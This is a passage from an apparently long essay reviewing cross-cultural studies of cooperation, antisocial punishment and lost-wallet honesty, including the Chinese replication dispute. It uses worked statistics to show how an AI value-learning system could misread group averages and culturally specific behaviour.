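Lamba was criticizing cultural group selection, the theory that groups whose norms help them cooperate tend to outcompete other groups. If so, people should be more willing to cooperate with those who share their norms. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, tested this among herders in northern Kenya. They asked 759 people from nine clans of the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana about 49 norms of pastoral life, on subjects such as raiding, crime and family.

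Handley and Mathew measured how far two groups differed by calculating cultural F_ST, the share of the variation in norms that lies between the groups. It ranged from 0.002 to 0.058 for clans and territorial sections of the same people, and from 0.087 to 0.215 for different peoples. Even for the two peoples who differed most, almost 80 percent of the variation was within groups.

The researchers measured cooperation with 16 short stories in which one character could help or harm another. Participants said whether the character should cooperate. One story was about sharing relief food with a hungry woman, and another about trusting a stranger to sell one's cow. When F_ST between the two characters' groups rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that a participant favored cooperation fell by nearly half.

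Cultural difference and geographic distance had a correlation of 0.93, so their effects are difficult to separate. Handley and Mathew found no significant effect of distance once they accounted for culture. They also note that differences in raiding norms, which were less closely tied to distance, were the strongest predictor of cooperation. These findings make distance a less likely explanation, but a sample of only four peoples cannot rule out other features of their relationships.

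The Rendille are an exception that shows how much those relationships can matter. They favored cooperating with the Samburu more than with another Rendille clan, although they shared more norms with that clan. Handley and Mathew explain that the Rendille are few and militarily weak, and depend on good relations with the stronger Samburu.

This study is good evidence that shared culture matters for whom people think one should help. However, it involved no money, and participants judged what a character should do instead of acting themselves, so villages could still differ greatly in how much people actually give.

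### How much a group average says about a person

If individual offers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, as the first project's figures roughly imply, their variance is 400. A between-group share of 12 percent is then 48, so the group averages have a standard deviation of √48, or 6.9 points. The other 352 lies within groups, so offers within a group have a standard deviation of √352, or 18.8 points.

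If group averages follow a bell curve, the expected gap between two randomly chosen groups is 2/√π times their standard deviation, or about 1.13 × 6.9 = 7.8 points. Now take one person at random from each group. The person from the higher group gives 7.8 points more on average, but the difference between two such people has a standard deviation of √2 × 18.8 = 26.5 points. The chance that the person from the higher group gives more is therefore

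Φ(7.8 / 26.5) = Φ(0.29) ≈ 0.62

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Real offers cluster at round numbers, so there would be many ties, and the 62 percent in effect counts half of them as wins.

The same calculation works for other shares:

| Between-group share of variance | Example | Typical gap between two averages (in standard deviations of individual choices) | Chance that the member of the higher group has the higher number |
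|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Public goods contributions in Pahari Korwa villages | 0.23 | 56% |
| 12% | Ultimatum offers in the first project | 0.39 | 62% |
| 23.5% | Ultimatum offers in the second project | 0.55 | 67% |
| 37.9% | Lowest offer left unpunished in the second project | 0.69 | 73% |

Some pairs of groups differ much more than is typical. Lamalera and the Quichua were 32 points apart, and under the same assumptions a random proposer from Lamalera would offer more than a random Quichua proposer 89 percent of the time. But for a typical pair of groups in the first project, an AI system that assumed a member of the higher-offering group was more generous than a member of the other would be wrong almost four times in ten. The same calculation applies to groups within one country, such as the Latino and White players from whom one AI system learned different levels of altruism.

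Knowing a person's group also barely improves predictions of what she will offer. A system that predicted the overall average for everyone would typically be off by 20 points, compared with 18.8 if it predicted each group's average.

An average may not describe a common choice. In the Tsimane' village of Jamanchi, the average private gift was 38.5 percent, but the most common gifts were 20 and 50 percent. A machine that gave away 38.5 percent on every villager's behalf would give too much for some and too little for others, and it might follow a rule that nobody in Jamanchi holds.

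Group averages are more useful for predicting totals, such as how much a hundred villagers will pay into a common fund. A system that serves one person could reasonably start from her group's average if it had no other information about her. It should sample several villages before treating that average as typical of her people, and rely on it less as it learns what she does and why.

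## Public goods games with punishment in sixteen cities

Two groups whose members care about the same things can have very different averages, because what a person gives often depends on what she expects others to give. Repeated public goods games show this effect because players can respond to one another. In small-scale societies, people had played such games only once. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, had groups in sixteen cities play for ten rounds, with and without a way to punish one another.

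The players were 1,120 undergraduates of similar age and class background, most of them strangers. They played anonymously on computers in groups of four. As is usual in these games, each player received 20 tokens per round, and each token put in the shared pool paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. In the version with punishment, players then saw what each of the others had contributed and could assign each of them up to ten punishment points. Each point cost the punisher one token and the target three. Targets did not learn who had punished them.

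| City | Average contribution without punishment (of 20 tokens) | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
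| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Without punishment, contributions fell over the ten rounds in almost every city. With punishment, they held steady or rose, but their levels varied widely between cities. In five cities, the option to punish did not significantly change contributions, although it had always raised them in similar experiments in the United States and Western Europe.

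The cities rank quite differently in the two columns, with a rank correlation of only about 0.3. Students in Muscat, Minsk and Dnipropetrovsk gave more than students in Boston when nobody could punish, and much less when everyone could. Melbourne rises from last place without punishment to eighth with it. The two columns therefore cannot both be good measures of how much students in each city care about their group.

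### Punishing people who gave more

Students in every city paid to punish people who had contributed less than they had, and the amounts differed only slightly between cities. But some students also punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. It was rarest in Boston and most common in Muscat. In some cities, students punished equal or higher contributors as harshly as free riders.

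Contributions were lower in cities where antisocial punishment was more common (rank correlation −0.90). Low contributors usually gave more after being punished, but they responded less in cities with a lot of antisocial punishment. This may be because a player who expects punishment whatever she does has little reason to give more.

Revenge is the most obvious motive for antisocial punishment. Students who had received more punishment in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next. They did not know who had punished them, so they may have targeted high contributors as the people most likely to have done it. But this pattern was strong in only seven cities, and Herrmann and colleagues list other possible motives. A competitive player may enjoy spending one token to cost someone else three, or may resent people whose generosity makes her look bad. Some antisocial punishers may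 have wanted to help the group. Punishing someone who gave 10 tokens counts as antisocial if the punisher also gave 10, even if she only hopes that the other player will give 15 next time.

The researchers also compared punishment with two national measures. The first was the strength of norms of civic cooperation, based on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries whether tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging are ever justified. The second was the rule of law, based on an index of how far people trust and obey their society's rules, police and courts. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where civic norms or the rule of law were weaker, and both relationships held when the researchers included the two measures in the same analysis. Students also punished free riders more in countries with stronger civic norms.

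These links are less certain than the significance tests suggest. The sixteen cities lie in only fifteen countries, but the researchers treated each group of four students as independent evidence about its country. With so few countries, many national characteristics will correlate with antisocial punishment, and individualism, for example, also did. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* describes a commentary in which the economist Herbert Gintis linked low antisocial punishment to democracy. That idea does not easily explain Chengdu, in China, where students engaged in relatively little antisocial punishment.

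### What later studies found

The definition of antisocial punishment is broad enough to include a student who gave nothing punishing someone who gave one token. In *Who punishes?*, Andrews (2024) reanalyzed the data by how much the targets had given. In most cities, players received 0.05 to 0.10 fewer tokens of punishment for each extra token they gave. There was no significant relationship in Riyadh or Muscat, and giving more did not attract more punishment in any city. So even in the cities with the most antisocial punishment, students as a whole did not single out generous people for punishment.

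Students also differed within the same city. In *Uncovering the heterogeneity behind cross-cultural variation in antisocial punishment*, Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni (2020) set aside 17.7 percent who never punished and classed 30.3 percent as punishing both antisocially and against free riders. In a 2019 working version, Bruhin and colleagues sorted all the students into two types. The antisocial type made up about a fifth of students in the English-speaking, Protestant European and East Asian cities. In the Arabic-speaking and formerly communist cities, it made up 44 to 59 percent. An AI system that treated antisocial punishment as a trait of everyone in those cities would be wrong about roughly half of the students.

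One-shot games with punishment gave a very different result. Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *The behavioral mechanisms of voluntary cooperation across culturally diverse societies*, had students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey play them. Antisocial punishment was close to zero in Morocco and Turkey and slightly higher in the other two countries. If people in some societies simply disliked high contributors, they should have punished them in a single round too, so the result fits the idea that much of the antisocial punishment in the sixteen cities came from feuds that developed over ten rounds. But Weber and colleagues cite earlier one-shot experiments in Russia in which players punished antisocially, so revenge is probably not the whole explanation.

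The effect of punishment also depends heavily on the rules of the game. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) confirmed in Southern Europe that antisocial punishment harms cooperation in the standard game. When the lowest contribution determined the whole group's outcome, players punished less and punishment raised contributions substantially. In an experiment in *The cost of noise*, average spending on antisocial punishment rose from 0.42 to 0.93 units when the researchers added a lot of randomness. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, 2025) tested 360 versions of the game with 7,100 participants. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a 43 percent gain to a 44 percent loss. A researcher who had picked a different version of the game might therefore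 have reached different conclusions about which societies punishment helps.

It is also uncertain whether antisocial punishment causes low contributions, since low cooperation might instead lead to antisocial punishment. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* provides some evidence against this reverse explanation. In a two-player game where the researchers controlled how many people cooperated, more cooperation led to more antisocial punishment. However, antisocial punishment cannot explain all of the differences between the sixteen cities. In cities where it later became common, students already gave less in the first round, before anyone had been punished, so they must have arrived with different attitudes to cooperation or different expectations of one another.

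### Same attitudes, different expectations

Many people are conditional cooperators, meaning they give more if they expect others to give more. Researchers can measure this willingness separately from expectations with a method the economists Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr introduced in 2001. Each player first chooses an ordinary contribution. She then states in a table how much she would give if the others gave 0 on average, how much if they gave 1, and so on up to 20. One randomly chosen member of each group has to contribute the amount in her table that matches the average of the other three members' ordinary contributions. Any row could cost her money, so she has good reason to fill it in truthfully. Finally, she guesses what the others gave and earns more for a better guess.

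The table measures her attitude, and the guess measures her belief. Looking up the guess in the table gives a prediction of her ordinary contribution.

Suppose the players in two groups all have the same table and give exactly what they expect the others to give on average. After each round, they expect the others to give the same amount again. At first, players in group A expect 16 tokens and players in group B expect 4.

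| Round | Group A, full matching | Group B, full matching | Group A, 80% matching | Group B, 80% matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 12.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 10.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 16 | 4 | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 16 | 4 | 1.7 | 0.4 |

With full matching, each member of group A earns 20 − 16 + 0.4 × 64 = 29.6 tokens per round, and each member of group B earns 20 − 4 + 0.4 × 16 = 22.4. An observer who saw only the contributions would think that people in group A were four times as generous, and watching more rounds would only make the observer more confident.

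The two groups can also have the same α and β in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. If everyone else gives the same amount, a player who gives one token less gains 0.6 tokens and ends up one token ahead of each of the others. The formula averages over the other players, so being ahead lowers her utility by β. If her β is above 0.6, she prefers to match them, whether they give 4 tokens or 16.

A machine that used IRL on group B's contributions might conclude that the group's members like to give 4. If one of them joined group A, the machine would give 4 on her behalf, making her a free rider even though she would have wanted to give 16. Her own contributions in group A would reveal the error.

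Real players usually give somewhat less than they expect from others. In the two right-hand columns of the table, all players give 80 percent of what they expect the others to give. Contributions fall towards zero in both groups, much as they did in the sixteen cities when players could not punish, and the gap between the groups nearly disappears. Punishment can prevent this decline, because a player who gives less than the others risks a fine, and early differences between groups can then last. In the data from Herrmann and colleagues, a group that gave one token more than another in the first round gave about 0.8 tokens more in later rounds, for the same amount of punishment.

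### How much expectations explain

Weber and colleagues used this method with 360 students in their four countries.

| Country | Expected from others, without punishment | Gave, without punishment | Gave, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8.88 | 7.10 | 8.06 |
| Britain | 8.72 | 7.88 | 10.39 |
| Morocco | 6.22 | 4.63 | 5.36 |
| Turkey | 8.38 | 5.65 | 5.47 |

Conditional cooperators were the most common type in all four countries, in similar proportions. In Morocco and Turkey, students' planned contributions rose by about 0.29 tokens for each extra token from the others, compared with 0.44 in the United States and Britain. Beliefs explain an estimated 37 percent of the gap in contributions between the two pairs of countries, and attitudes 14 percent.

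They conclude that beliefs mostly drive the differences. Beliefs explain more of the gap than attitudes in these data, but about half of it remains unexplained. The evidence for beliefs is also much stronger in Morocco than in Turkey, where students expected nearly as much from others as American students did, yet gave about 1.5 tokens less.

The students played with strangers and got no feedback before stating their expectations, so they must have brought those expectations from outside the laboratory. In the World Values Survey, 20 percent of Moroccans agreed that most people try to take advantage of them, compared with 5 percent of people in Britain. Weber and colleagues also cite a 2019 study in Italy, which found that northerners and southerners were similarly willing to match others, but northerners expected more from others.

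Students punished free riders about equally in the two pairs of countries, but American and British students were more likely to expect punishment. Only they gave significantly more when punishment was possible.

### What people do and what they endorse

Antisocial punishment is also a problem for value learning, because a student who pays a token to punish a high contributor reveals a preference that she might not stand by on reflection.

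When players choose the rules, they don't seem to want this kind of punishment. In *Who to punish?*, Ertan, Page and Putterman (2009) let groups vote on whom members could punish. In 160 group votes, no group allowed punishment of high contributors, while groups gradually came to allow punishment of low contributors. A majority vote can hide a minority who disagree, and students in Muscat or Athens might vote differently. Still, the result suggests that people may do things on impulse during a game that few would vote to allow.

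People also seem willing to live under rules against free riding. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of an earlier experiment in seven European laboratories. Participants could choose whether to join a group whose members could reward cooperators and punish defectors, and in five of the laboratories most joined one. Among the countries in the sixteen-city study, the lowest score for civic norms was 6.91, on a scale where 1 means that cheating the public is fully justified and 10 that it never is. Condemning tax evasion in a survey requires no sacrifice, but nothing in these answers suggests that people in any of those countries admire free riders.

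*The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement* (Otto, 2026) describes honor codes under which a person who suffers an offense loses moral standing until he responds. The code of the Pashtun tribes, for instance, demands revenge for dishonesty. Someone who lives by such a code may fully endorse revenge, but he might still regret taking it anonymously in a public goods game if he learned that his target had never punished him.

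One reason to let behavior guide an AI system anyway is that people pay real money for their choices in these games, whereas anyone can give a respectable answer to a survey. Another is that outsiders often misread unfamiliar behavior. When Au and Gnau players refused generous offers, they seemed to be making mistakes until anthropologists explained that large gifts create debts. The label "antisocial" also comes from researchers, and most earlier research on punishment was done in places where antisocial punishment is rare. Developers who dismissed whatever they found strange could impose their own norms on everyone else.

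These are good reasons to investigate a pattern before judging it, but weak reasons to promote it. People may comply only because others would punish them if they didn't. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* reports an experiment with a game in which contributing harmed the group. In one version, players contributed 5.6 units on average when others could punish them and 1.6 when nobody could. A machine that observed only the games with punishment would infer that players wanted to make contributions that left them all poorer.

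The people being punished also have values. Each point of punishment in the sixteen cities destroyed one of the punisher's tokens and three of the target's, and the target had no say. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* points out that the generosity antisocial punishers penalize benefits everyone else in the group, including the punishers.

A machine that promoted the behavior it observed could also make low expectations come true. In group B, it would recommend giving 4, which would confirm everyone's pessimism. If it instead showed the members one another's contribution tables, they could agree to give 20 and earn 32 each without changing their values.

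Information of this kind would not settle a disagreement about honor and revenge. Holding the vote on punishment rules in Muscat and Athens, after students have played both with and without punishment, would be a better guide. If the students vote to forbid punishing high contributors, an AI system should not treat their earlier punishment of high contributors as something they want more of. If they vote to allow it, the system's designers would face a real conflict between the values of the students who punish and the values of those they punish.

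## Lost wallets in forty countries and the repeat in China

The students in the sixteen cities knew they were in an experiment and had to make sense of an unfamiliar game. Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) avoided both problems in *Civic honesty around the globe* by giving people a stranger's lost wallet, a familiar situation, without telling them they were being studied.

Research assistants in 355 cities across 40 countries handed in 17,303 wallets at banks, hotels, post offices, cultural venues such as museums, and public offices such as police stations. Each time, the assistant told an employee at the counter that the wallet had been lying in the street around the corner, asked the employee to take care of it, and hurried off without leaving contact details.

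The wallets were transparent card cases, so employees could see what was inside. Each held a key, a grocery list in the local language, and three business cards with a man's name and an email address unique to that wallet. Some wallets, chosen at random, also held money worth $13.45 at local prices. The researchers counted a wallet as reported if someone wrote to its email address within 100 days.

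Employees reported 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with it. They were more likely to report wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the team also tried wallets with $94.15. Employees there reported 46 percent of the wallets with no money, 61 percent of those with the smaller sum and 72 percent of those with the larger. The team also asked members of the public and academic economists to predict the American results. Only 18 percent of the members of the public and 29 percent of the economists predicted that reporting would rise with the money. On average, the public thought it would fall from 73 to 55 percent, and the economists thought it would stay about the same.

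Cohn and colleagues attribute the result to concern for the owner and a dislike of seeing oneself as a thief. They tested for concern by leaving the key out of some wallets. A key is useful only to the owner, and employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet that had one. Surveys support the second motive, since people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Fear of getting caught is a less likely explanation, because neither security cameras nor bystanders accounted for the effect of money.

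National reporting rates ranged from 14 to 76 percent. According to Nairobi News' *People likelier to return wallets with more cash, new study shows*, Switzerland and Norway both passed 70 percent, while China came last. The ranking attracted a lot of attention, although the South China Morning Post pointed out in *Are people in China less honest than Americans and Europeans?* that ranking countries was not the study's main purpose.

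The ranking of countries is much less certain than the effect of money, because it compares people who may differ in everything that affects whether an employee writes to a stranger. The researchers measured the effect of money by comparing people within the same country, who had roughly the same habits and used email about equally.

### Wallets in the drawer

A group of Chinese researchers (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) suspected that email was the problem. They repeated the experiment with 496 wallets in ten Chinese cities, and also recorded whether they could get each wallet back by returning to ask for it. Employees emailed the owners of 27.4 percent of the wallets, but the team recovered 77.8 percent, according to *中国人诚信度排名垫底?* ("Does Chinese honesty rank last?") on the Chinese portal NetEase.

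Heretical Insights, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, a newsletter essay that defends China's reputation, breaks the results down further:

| | Wallets without money | Wallets with money |
|---|---|---|
| Someone emailed the owner | 22.2% | 32.7% |
| The team recovered the wallet | 77.0% | 78.6% |
| The team recovered the wallet with everything in it | 75.0% | 65.7% |

The team recovered 77.8 percent of the wallets, and 27.4 percent led to an email. Even if the team recovered every wallet that led to an email, employees must have kept at least 50.4 percent of all the wallets without emailing anyone and then handed them over on request.

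Cohn and colleagues define civic honesty as voluntarily refraining from opportunistic behavior. An employee who puts a wallet in a drawer and returns it when asked meets that definition. Emailing the owner requires initiative and being used to writing emails, besides honesty. But an owner who dropped his wallet in the street can't know which counter it ended up at, so an honest employee who only keeps it safe may not help him much.

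Some employees counted in the recovery rate may have meant to keep the wallet but given it up because someone came to ask for it. A commenter on a blog post about the dispute noted that people everywhere are more likely to hand over a wallet when someone asks for it in person. The original experiment had no return visits, so nobody knows what the recovery rate would be in Switzerland or Peru. China Daily (2023) wrote that the Chinese team had debunked the original paper, which overstates the result. The repeat gives good reason not to read China's last place as a sign of dishonesty, but it doesn't show where China should rank.

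### The argument over collectivism

As an explanation, Yang and colleagues proposed that people in collectivist cultures, which put more weight on the group than on the individual, express honesty by safeguarding a wallet, while people in individualist cultures contact the owner. In the original data, more collectivist countries had lower email rates. Yang and colleagues reported that within China, employees in more collectivist provinces were more likely to keep wallets safe. One of their measures of collectivism was the share of a province's farmland used for rice, a crop that requires neighbors to cooperate.

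Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn, three of the original researchers, describe an error in the Chinese analysis in *Additional Details for "A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures"*. The statistical model included a separate baseline for each city as well as an effect of rice farming. But all the wallets in a city have the same rice figure, so the baselines already account for everything that rice could explain. The estimate for rice then depends on which city the software uses as its point of comparison, a choice that should make no difference. The coefficient was 0.456 with Beijing and −1.989 with Shanghai. Without the city baselines, it was 0.097 and no longer significant. The researchers tried 4,400 versions of the model and found no significant effect of collectivism in any of them.

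In *Reply to Tannenbaum et al.* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2023), members of the Chinese team answered that they had measured collectivism by province, not by city, and that their sample was too small to rule out a real effect. In *A bizarre failure in the review process at PNAS* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman judged the first answer wrong, because a province's figure is also the same for every wallet in a city. The second answer is fair, but it also means the data could not support the original Chinese paper's strong claim about collectivism.

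Tannenbaum and colleagues also argued that emailing is a better sign of honesty than safekeeping. When someone emailed the owner, the team got the wallet back with everything in it 88 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent when nobody did. An email is therefore some evidence of honesty, but an observer who took silence for dishonesty would have been wrong about most of the employees who didn't email, because their wallets came back complete.

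The two teams also disagreed about what people in China consider honest. According to Heretical Insights, 84.59 percent of respondents in a national survey by Yang and colleagues counted safekeeping as part of civic honesty, and 61.52 percent counted contacting the owner. The original researchers recoded the answers and found that more than twice as many people endorsed emailing as safekeeping. Both counts can be right, because the recoding put people who endorsed both duties in the emailing group. Either way, most respondents thought one should contact the owner, yet employees did so for only about a quarter of the wallets, so something other than their idea of honesty must have stopped many employees.

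The last row of the table above seems to show that money made people less honest, which led to a further dispute. Tannenbaum and colleagues pointed out that nobody can steal money from an empty wallet. They simulated the experiment 10,000 times, assuming that money didn't affect honesty, and 41 percent of the simulations still produced a significant effect, instead of the expected 5 percent. The Chinese team objected that about a quarter of the simulated cases were impossible, such as empty wallets that lost money. This objection fails because the simulation resets those losses to zero before scoring the wallets.

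### A code instead of an email address

A simpler explanation for the low email rate is that many people in China rarely use email. In *Randomized studies in China...*, Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked Chinese participants how likely they would be to put different contact details on their own belongings. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.1 for WeChat, the country's main messaging app, and 3.6 for email.

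The researchers then handed in 660 wallets in Shanghai and Beijing. None contained money, and each had a code that opened a WeChat page from which the recipient could call the owner. Recipients reported 59.3 percent of the wallets. In the original experiment, employees in China had reported only 7 percent of the wallets without money.

Hung and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly. They used two cities instead of eight and went to pharmacies instead of banks and post offices. About three-quarters of their wallets also came with a message meant to encourage reporting, such as one saying the contents might be precious to the owner. Tapping a phone screen is also easier than writing an email in any country. Still, these differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 52 points, and ease of contact is part of what the researchers wanted to test.

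They also found a motive that Cohn and colleagues had not considered. Some people in China suspect that a lost wallet is a trap and that the owner will claim a large sum is missing. In an online experiment with 1,052 people, this suspicion was stronger for a wallet with no money than for one with a lot. So part of the effect of money in China may come from reduced fear of a scam. An honest person who fears a false accusation has a good reason not to contact the owner of a wallet with no money.

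### When the same act means different things

A measure has measurement equivalence if it relates to the underlying trait in the same way in every group. If emailing were an equivalent measure of honesty, equally honest people would be equally likely to send an email wherever they lived. The Chinese results make this very doubtful.

The explanation that Cohn and colleagues give for their results shows where a learner would go wrong. In simplified form, an employee writes to the owner if

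A + T > M + E

where A is her concern for the owner, T is her dislike of feeling like a thief, M is the money she could keep, and E is the effort of writing. Suppose that A + T is 20 for employees in two countries and that M is 13. In a country where everyone has email open at work, E might be 2, and employees write because 20 is more than 15. Where people seldom use email, E might be 10, and they do not write because 20 is less than 23. An IRL system that assumed an E of 2 everywhere would conclude that the second group cares less about owners or minds stealing less.

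The formula also leaves out the option of keeping the wallet in a drawer. An employee who does this avoids the effort of reporting it but doesn't take the money. If a learner's model includes only reporting and stealing, the learner has to treat her silence as theft.

Two hypothetical populations of 100 employees each contain 80 honest people and 20 who would keep the wallet. In population A, nine out of ten honest people email the owner. In population B, three out of ten do, and the other honest people store the wallet until someone comes for it.

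| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, and emails the owner | 72 | 24 |
| Honest, and stores the wallet | 8 | 56 |
| Keeps the wallet | 20 | 20 |
| Honest people, as inferred from emails | 80 | 27 |
| Wallets recovered on request | 80 | 80 |

A learner trained on population A would have learned that 90 percent of honest people send an email. It would divide the 24 emails from population B by 0.9 and infer that only 27 of the 100 employees were honest. It would also misjudge individuals who send no email, because 29 percent of them are honest in population A (8 of 28), compared with 74 percent in population B (56 of 76). Data from more wallets would only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong answer.

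To correct the ranking, the learner needs data from both populations on return visits to ask for the wallet. If it had only emails from A and only return visits from B, it would compare 72 with 80 and conclude that B was more honest. Readers make this mistake when they compare China's 77.8 percent with other countries' email rates. Return visits would overstate honesty, since some of the 20 dishonest people in each population would hand over the wallet when asked. If half of them did, the learner would count 90 honest people in each population and still rank the two equally. It would wrongly rank one population higher if dishonest people there gave in more easily than in the other.

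Return visits also don't explain why people in B send so few emails. Replacing the email address with a messaging code would help explain this. If reports in B then rose to about 72, the obstacle was the effort of using email. If they stayed at 24, people in B might believe that an honest finder waits for the owner to come. Krupka and Weber's method of paying people to match one another's ratings could show whether they share this belief.

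Cohn and colleagues found that reporting rates were higher in countries with better education, more inclusive political institutions and moral norms that extend beyond one's own group. This suggests that the rates reflect more than email habits, though people in such countries may also use email more at work. How honest a country looks can also depend on the test, as the economist David Hugh-Jones found when he paid people to report that a coin had landed heads and also gave them an online quiz (Science Focus, *These are the most dishonest countries in the world, according to science*).

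The original team noticed the problem in one country. Heretical Insights quotes Tannenbaum as saying that they had planned to include Japan, but in pilot tests people took the wallets to a nearby police booth instead of contacting the owner. The team could no longer tell which counter each wallet had come from, so they left Japan out. If they had included it and counted only emails, conscientious people who took wallets to the police would have counted as dishonest. An AI system that learned from digital records would have the same problem, because it could read an email but would usually have no record of a wallet in a drawer or at a police booth.

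## Whether game choices match daily life and last over time

The researchers who handed in lost wallets watched people at work, in a familiar situation. An AI system that learned from economic games would learn only from what people do with a researcher's money, and would then have to act for them in other matters, perhaps years later. This can work only if people who give more in games also give more in daily life, and if they still give more when researchers test them again. Neither condition seems to hold very well for a single choice by one person.

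### Digging a well and holding a feast

In Cosincho, a Tsimane' village of about 215 people in Bolivia, researchers recorded for a year who visited whom, who drank whose beer and who ate whose food. Villagers also played the dictator and ultimatum games for about a day's wage. Gurven and Winking compared the villagers' game choices with the records of daily life in *Collective Action in Action*.

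One of the comparisons involved a well. Villagers complained that the river water made them sick, so the research team bought concrete to finish an abandoned well. The chief went from house to house asking all 41 eligible men to help. Anyone could use the finished well, even if he hadn't worked on it, so the men faced much the same choice as players in a public goods game. Nineteen of them worked at least once during the roughly nine days of work.

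Among the 18 men who had also made offers in the games, the number of days worked on the well had a correlation of −0.21 with dictator gifts and 0.14 with ultimatum offers. Neither correlation differs reliably from zero. With so few men, the true correlation with dictator gifts could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.62 and 0.29. Where a man lived seems to have mattered much more. None of the 14 men who lived near the main river, at least 20 minutes' walk from the well, worked on it.

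The other comparisons gave similar results. Villagers who gave more of their food to people outside their immediate family offered more in the ultimatum game, but did not give more in the dictator game. Those who often drank other people's beer gave somewhat less in the dictator game (a correlation of −0.33 among 35 people). These were the only two of 20 tests that met the researchers' rather lenient significance threshold, and chance alone would produce about two. Neither met it after correction for the number of tests. Gurven and Winking calculate that if the true correlations had all been 0.4, as many as 13 tests would have met the threshold. Their samples are too small to rule out a weak link between games and daily life, but the results make a strong one unlikely.

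In Fátima, a larger village, a visiting priest announced a feast a week after villagers had played the third-party punishment game, and asked everyone to bring food. Ten of the 85 households helped, and people from 34 households ate. Among 23 players, the correlation between helping and offers in the game was 0.09.

The measures of daily life barely agreed with one another either. Only one of the 15 pairs was significantly correlated. People who worked more on the well came from households that served more beer to visitors, with a correlation of 0.45 among 27 people. So there was little sign of a general helpfulness that the games could have measured. Visiting and drinking are poor signs of generosity, and the researchers had not collected these records for this purpose. The well and the feast are better tests, because people were asking others to give time or food.

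The same proposers' offers in the dictator and ultimatum games did correlate with each other. Someone comparing the two games would therefore have found the villagers consistent, and might have expected them to be consistent at the well too.

Gurven and Winking cite a similar result from the Aché of Paraguay. How much food an Aché person shared did not predict how they played ultimatum or public goods games, even in a version where everyone could see the choices. This fits the view of Pisor and colleagues, who cite the anthropologist Polly Wiessner's work on experimental games among the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa to support their claim that anonymous games are less valid where people rarely deal with markets or strangers.

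### Requests outside a London laboratory

If games failed to predict behavior only because participants were unfamiliar with markets and strangers, they should predict it well in a large city. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) tested this in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* with 363 people in London, mostly current and former students. Participants played seven games in one session, including versions of the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games.

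On another day that week, the researchers paid each participant £30 in small notes and coins. As participants left, one at a time, an assistant outside asked each of them for one of five favors: to help carry two boxes downstairs, to lend a phone, or to donate to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory itself.

Of 48 correlations between game decisions and responses to the requests, one was significant at the 5 percent level, and chance alone would produce two or three. It linked sending money in the trust game to giving to the children's charity. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez think it was probably a coincidence, since there is no obvious reason why trust should predict this donation better than dictator gifts do. LSE's *Carrying firewood* reports that one of 40 correlations was significant in the published version of the study, and none after correction for the number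 of tests.

This study could also have missed weak links. Between 44 and 73 people faced each request, and with 50 people a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant. For decisions that only half of the participants made, it has to reach about 0.40. People's choices also varied little in some situations. For example, 88 percent agreed to carry the boxes.

The published version, *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019), also pools earlier studies. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that 39.7 percent of the correlations in those studies were significant and that the average correlation was 0.14.

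We can translate a correlation r into a chance of ranking two people correctly. If both measures follow bell curves, the chance that the person who gives more in the game also gives more in life is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If the correlation is 0.14, an AI system that used a single game to guess which of two people was more generous in daily life would be right about 54 percent of the time, slightly better than a coin toss.

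Even 0.14 may be too high. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) notes that economists have never settled which real situations the games should predict. Researchers have compared game choices with behaviors as different as fishing for shrimp, drinking beer and registering books in a library. They can dismiss a missing correlation by saying that the game was never meant to predict that behavior, or explain a correlation with an analogy they think of afterwards, so positive results are more likely to be published. To make later tests more systematic, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla used published papers and a survey to collect the situations that economists expect the games to predict. Household and social life, charity and work relations were among the most common in the papers they reviewed from leading journals.

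### Making a game resemble the situation

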